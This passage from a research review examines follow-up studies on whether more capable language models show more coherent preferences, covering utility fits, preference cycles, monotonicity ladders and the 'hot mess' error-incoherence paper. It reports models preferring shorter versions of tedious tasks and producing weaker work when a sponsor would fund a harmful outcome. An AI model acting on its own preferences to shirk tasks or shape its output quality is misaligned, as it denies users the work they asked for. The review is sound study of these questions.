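The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* also presents the study as a challenge to the common view that language models are passive tools, and doesn't mention coherence theorems or an earlier forecast. In the online discussion, the readers who objected to the order effects asked whether the study had measured real preferences, not whether anyone had predicted them. Later, 1a3orn still knew of no experiment that tied the abstract argument for coherence to real minds.

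It is harder to find a dated statement in which Omohundro, Yudkowsky or Grace claims the trend as a successful prediction. One may exist in a social media post, but it wouldn't change the likelihood ratio, which depends on what the thesis implied before the result. Such a statement would matter if it changed the thesis to claim the credit. Bales's 2023 version of the prediction was about AGIs. Anyone who now says the prediction also covered Qwen2.5 0.5B and GPT-4o is extending that version after seeing the results for those models.

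In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety also writes that if today's models already have structured preferences, more advanced ones "may display even stronger forms of goal-directed behavior." This forecast is weak because it only says "may", but unlike the older essays, it starts from language models and a measured trend, so results from newer models can be direct evidence for or against it.

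## Has the trend held up in tests made since?

Unlike the writers of the earlier essays, Mazeika and colleagues committed themselves to a claim about chat models. On February 12, 2025, they published the claim that more capable language models have more coherent preferences. It specified a measure and a direction, so anyone who tests newer models is testing a forecast. These later tests are a better test of the claim than the original study because other researchers chose the measures and mostly used models that didn't exist when the claim was published, so nobody could have fitted the claim to the results.

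The results so far are mixed. Researchers who counted preference cycles in newer models found the trend again, but others who checked whether a model's choices respond consistently to improvements in an outcome did not. A third group found no steady relationship between a model's size and how much its errors vary.

A successful repeat supports the trend more than it supports the coherence thesis, because the same result would be expected if larger models were just steadier about everything. Tests in which a model acts on its preferences or takes risks are better at separating the two views, because steadiness alone explains less of their results.

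### The same fit on newer models

The closest repeat is Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which fitted a Thurstonian model to the choices of seven newer language models on four separate sets of outcomes. Three sets covered numbers of lives saved, among people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species. The fourth covered political policies. On held-out pairs, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices on average, and the lowest figure for any model on any set was 88.9%. GPT-4o's figure in the 2025 study was 92.0%.

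The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because numbers of lives are easier to rank than a mixture of kayaks and elections. But the repeat shows that good fits don't depend on the original list of outcomes or the original team. It provides little evidence about how fit changes with capability, because the seven models' averages barely differ. They all lie between 93.4% and 95.6%, with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 at 93.6%.

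### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues looked for the trend in revealed preferences. They tested 20 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, a model saw two questions of the kind people post on the website Quora, picked the one it would prefer to answer, and answered it. In another, it picked one of two professional tasks and started work. (The researchers cut off this work after 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, to save money, but the models had no way of knowing that when they chose.)

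On the Quora questions, cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67, compared with −0.787 in the 2025 study. The two results are consistent, since the 95% confidence interval with 20 models runs from about −0.86 to −0.32. Six alternative measures gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. One of them was the model's release date, at −0.69, so the trend might reflect newer training methods as much as greater capability. On the professional tasks, the same six measures gave weaker correlations, between −0.41 and −0.63.

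Position bias complicates these results. Wang and colleagues put the options in random order but, unlike Mazeika and colleagues, didn't average over both orders when they counted cycles. A model that always picks the first option therefore makes random choices, which will produce cycles in 25% of triads. When they left out the most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for the Quora questions, with 14 models remaining, and to −0.25 for the professional tasks, with 13. The second correlation is too weak to distinguish from no trend.

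Wang and colleagues consider the full results more representative, because a preference that depends on the order of the options is incoherent whatever the cause. They are right as far as the money pump is concerned, since a trader who controls the order of the offers could take money from a model that accepts whichever comes first. But if much of the trend consists of weak models losing their position bias, the improvement is narrower than "more coherent preferences" suggests.

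The improvement may also come partly from *reasoning*, which here means writing out a train of thought before answering. The six least capable models in the study answered without reasoning, while the six most capable could all use it. All six models that Wang and colleagues excluded from the Quora results for position bias also answered without reasoning. Capability and reasoning are too closely correlated in this sample to tell which one reduces the cycles.

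Some of the preferences are surprising for a helpful assistant. Given a choice between a short and a long version of the same job, models picked the short version more often when the job was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This gap tended to be larger in more capable models. Developers presumably want assistants to do tedious work willingly, so this counts somewhat against the idea that the measured preferences belong only to the assistant character. It is consistent with the idea that models get their preferences from human writing, where people rarely describe tasks like alphabetizing as enjoyable.

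A model that carries out the task it chooses does more than state a preference, though it still loses nothing by choosing inconsistently. Other tests of revealed preferences are further from real action. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the general principles that models endorse with their decisions in detailed scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that deciding what to do about an imaginary runaway trolley is still answering a hypothetical question.

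### Does a model work harder for what it prefers?

After fitting the utilities, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether they motivate the models to do better work. They asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome was near either the top or the bottom of the model's ranking. A panel of three other language models then compared the two versions, one for each outcome, without knowing which was which.

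An expected-utility maximizer that could do better work by trying harder would do so for the outcome it preferred. The models didn't do this, as the version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, with a confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. They had room to improve, because urging them to make an effort produced the better version 76.8% of the time. The sponsor did affect their work when winning would fund something plainly harmful. That work won only 40.5% of the time against work written when the prompt mentioned no sponsor.

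A model might doubt that any sponsor exists, or might treat the prize as irrelevant to doing the job well. Even so, this is the kind of test on which the coherence thesis should have an advantage over its rivals, and it failed to show one. All seven models had orderly stated preferences, and those preferences made no detectable difference to how well they worked. (Zhou and Ackerman also cite an earlier experiment in which models' preferences did predict which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks.)

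### Seven generators and a horse

Ajayi and colleagues changed the measure differently. They argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes proves little, because real values should extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a generator to a horse should also choose a better generator over the horse.

They took outcomes from the 2025 list, identified a feature that made each one more or less desirable, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. With the original in the middle, these made a seven-step ladder. A second model, GPT-5.5, checked the ladders. In one check, it had to put all seven versions back in the intended order after they were shuffled. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed every check.

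Each step of every ladder was then paired with the same 30 comparison statements, with 20 answers collected per pair, as in the 2025 study. Each combination of ladder and comparison statement gives a seven-point curve, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. *Strict monotonicity* is the share of these curves that never go down.

Imagine a ladder that runs from a generator that barely works to an excellent one, with a horse as the comparison. Two models might choose the generator this many times out of 20:

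Passes: 2, 4, 7, 11, 13, 15, 18

Fails: 2, 4, 7, 11, 9, 15, 18

The second model prefers the generator at step 4 to the horse by 11 to 9, but prefers the horse to the better generator at step 5 by the same margin. If it also picks the step 5 generator over the step 4 one when asked directly, it has a preference cycle.

Models almost always pick the better version when asked directly. The table shows this for the three sizes of GPT-5.4, along with strict monotonicity and the share of curves with a statistically significant overall rise.

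| Measure | Nano | Mini | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity, without reasoning | 25.3% | 54.1% | 41.3% |
| Strict monotonicity, with reasoning | 58.2% | 74.3% | 58.6% |
| Picks the better version when asked directly, without reasoning | 95.8% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| Picks the better version when asked directly, with reasoning | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Curves with a significant rise, without reasoning | 86.1% | 82.3% | 77.2% |
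| Curves with a significant rise, with reasoning | 76.8% | 70.0% | 66.3% |

Strict monotonicity rises from Nano to Mini, then falls at Standard, with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't emerge from capability, and that reasoning matters more than size, since Nano with reasoning scores higher than Standard without it. The evidence that reasoning matters more comes mostly from GPT-5.4. Reasoning added only 4.1 percentage points for Opus 4.6 and 2.1 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, and it lowered the score of the Chinese model GLM-4.5 by 8.8 points.

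Comparisons across model families don't support the trend either. Llama 3.1 8B scores 12 on the capability index that Wang and colleagues use, and 60.0% on strict monotonicity. Opus 4.6 scores 53 and 80.1%, and GPT-5.4 scores 57 and 58.6%. The monotonicity scores for the two larger models are with reasoning.

### How much can the ladders show?

Three sizes of one model make a small sample. In the 2025 study, the accuracy of the utilities had a correlation of 0.756 with MMLU scores. If both quantities are normally distributed, the model with the lower MMLU score would still have the more accurate utilities in about 23% of randomly chosen pairs. It is therefore not very surprising that Mini came out ahead of Standard, even if the trend is real. The smaller models may also owe some of their coherence to *distillation*, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Ajayi and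 colleagues suggest that distillation itself might make a model more coherent. If it does, comparing these three models doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The score is also strict, because a curve has six steps up and a dip at any one of them fails the whole curve. If dips occurred independently, GPT-5.4 Standard's score of 41.3% without reasoning would mean that it avoided a dip at 86% of steps. The figure would be 90% for Mini and 80% for Nano. The ranking is the same, but the differences are much smaller.

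Not every dip is a cycle, either. A drop from 18 wins to 17 fails the curve, although the model clearly prefers both generators to the horse. The Thurstonian model even allows such drops. Suppose the step 6 generator has an average utility of 1.5 and a variance of 0.5, the step 7 generator has 1.7 and 2, and a ceramic mug has −0.5 and 0.5. The chances of beating the mug are

Step 6: Φ(2.0 / √1) = 0.98

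Step 7: Φ(2.2 / √2.5) = 0.92

The better generator has the higher average appeal but is chosen over the mug less often than the worse one, because its appeal varies more. A language model that behaved this way would fit the 2025 study's formula exactly and fail the ladder test.

Ajayi and colleagues reduced one kind of noise by setting the temperature to 0, so that a model should nearly always give the same answer to the same prompt. Most dips are therefore unlikely to come from random sampling. But at temperature 0, a model that is almost indifferent between a generator and a horse may switch completely because of a trivial difference in wording, and the switch will look like a firm reversal.

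In other respects the score is lenient. A model that chooses the horse over all seven generators passes with seven zeros. A model can coherently prefer one option to every generator, as it might with a cure for cancer, but such a curve doesn't show whether the generator's quality affects the model's choices. Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest score and notably flat curves. Only 58.0% of its curves rise significantly, so at least 22% pass without a significant rise. Larger models may have fewer significant rises because their firmer preferences leave fewer close choices.

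The models do much better on the looser measures. Averaged over all 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting, 77.2% of curves rise significantly. For 95.1% of the combinations of model and ladder, knowing the step helps to predict choices that the researchers held back. Ajayi and colleagues accept that models respond to how good an outcome is, but they object that these responses don't form a consistent ranking.

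Ajayi and colleagues also doubt that the dips are just imprecision, because they occur more in some subjects than in others. Without reasoning, models averaged 38% on personal freedom and 40% on religion, but 68% on life and species. The researchers suggest that the models are faithfully reproducing disagreements in human writing. That seems plausible, but a few awkwardly worded steps could produce the same pattern, because religion has only one ladder, personal freedom has three, and life and species has four.

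The base version of GLM-4.5, trained only to predict text, scored 10.1%, compared with 79.5% for the finished chat model without reasoning. This fits the idea that coherence comes with the assistant character, and it is the opposite of what Moore and colleagues found for Llama 3. But the researchers scored the base model by the probabilities it gave to the two letters instead of by written answers. If that method picked up small dips that written answers hide, the real gap is smaller.

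### When fewer errors look less coherent

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, didn't measure preferences. They asked whether a model that gets something wrong does so in the same way each time. A machine competently pursuing the wrong goal would fail consistently, while a "hot mess" would fail in a different way at each attempt. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

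error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the individual answers scatter around that average. They define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by error. It is 0 if all the error comes from bias and 1 if it all comes from variance.

For one kind of task, they had models write code and recorded which automatic tests it passed. Take a single test, score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose the model's code passes with probability *q*. Then

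bias² = (1 − q)²

variance = q(1 − q)

error = (1 − q)² + q(1 − q) = 1 − q

variance / error = q

For a single test, error-incoherence equals the success rate. A model that improves from 60% to 95% therefore becomes more incoherent by this measure, even though its variance falls from 0.24 to about 0.05.

If a model goes from choosing the outcome it ranks higher in 60% of its answers to choosing it in 95%, its confidence rises, its preferences form fewer cycles and a utility function fits its choices better. These measures depend on how much the answers vary, whereas error-incoherence depends on the share of the remaining error that comes from variation. That share can grow while the variation shrinks, so the model can become more coherent in the 2025 sense even as its error-incoherence rises.

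Across many tests, error-incoherence can also fall as a model improves. If a model passes nine tests every time and fails the tenth every time, its error-incoherence is 0.

Hägele and colleagues gave MMLU questions to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. As the models grew, error-incoherence (the share of error that comes from variance between attempts) fell on the easiest questions. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose, though the rise was noisy. Much of this may result from how the measure is calculated. As models improve, they begin to succeed occasionally on hard questions they used to fail every time, which adds variance. On easy questions, they stop making occasional slips, leaving the mistakes they make every time.

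They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger ones came closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of their error.

Their most consistent finding concerns how long a model worked rather than how large it was. In every setting they tried, a model's errors varied more when it reasoned longer or took more actions. This held even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the effect might come from the questions rather than the models.

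### "Cross-sample error-consistency"

The abstract of the hot mess paper emphasizes that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls this selective, because coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. For example, the error-incoherence of Google's Gemma 3 models on MMLU fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

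The critic also imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, but it makes hardly any errors. Calling such a model a hot mess would be very misleading, and there is no reason to expect it to be bad at pursuing a goal.

In one reply in the same discussion, the research team concedes that the word "coherence" caused confusion and proposes "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. In another, the team defends the finding on size, pointing out that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison show a clear positive relationship between intelligence and incoherence. But those two settings are the networks that imitate an optimizer and Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey of opinions. Results are mixed in the third, the only one with real language models. In the revised summary of their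 work, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

The second reply also narrows the disagreement with the coherence thesis. It says that as models get smarter, "we expect them to act more like optimizers" for the outcomes developers trained them to achieve, and that the open question is what their remaining failures will look like. Omohundro could have accepted that expectation. The hot mess results therefore neither refute the 2025 trend nor confirm Sohl-Dickstein's original forecast that smarter systems would be less coherent overall.

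One participant in the discussion wasn't concerned about the results either way, because the argument linking coherence to the ability to plan doesn't depend on how any particular existing AI system behaves. On that view, the 2025 trend can't support the argument.

### Newer work on gambles

The 2025 lottery results were the most compatible with the coherence thesis, but later studies of risk have mostly addressed other questions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Wang et al., 2026) found that every model tested was risk-averse, some much more than others.

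Risk aversion is consistent with maximizing expected utility. Suppose the utility of a sum of money is its square root, so that $100 has a utility of 10 and $0 has a utility of 0. A coin flip between them has an expected utility of 5, the same as a certain $25. An expected-utility maximizer with these preferences would therefore take a certain $30 over the flip, even though the flip pays $50 on average. Coherence depends on whether a single utility function accounts for all of a model's choices between gambles, however cautious they are.

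*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) comes closer to that question. Wang and colleagues ask a model what it believes the probabilities are and estimate its utilities from its decisions. This lets them separate mistaken beliefs from objectionable preferences, which wasn't possible with the implicit lotteries of 2025. Models sometimes fell observably short of maximizing expected utility, and the paper summarizes the result as "only moderate internal coherence". This doesn't show whether the trend has held, because models can fall well short of the standard and still be closer to it than their predecessors were.

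*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests the four conditions of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem separately, using lotteries. This is useful because a model can pass some tests and fail others. For example, its preferences among lotteries could contain no cycles, and it could still make the choices in Allais's puzzle that violate independence.
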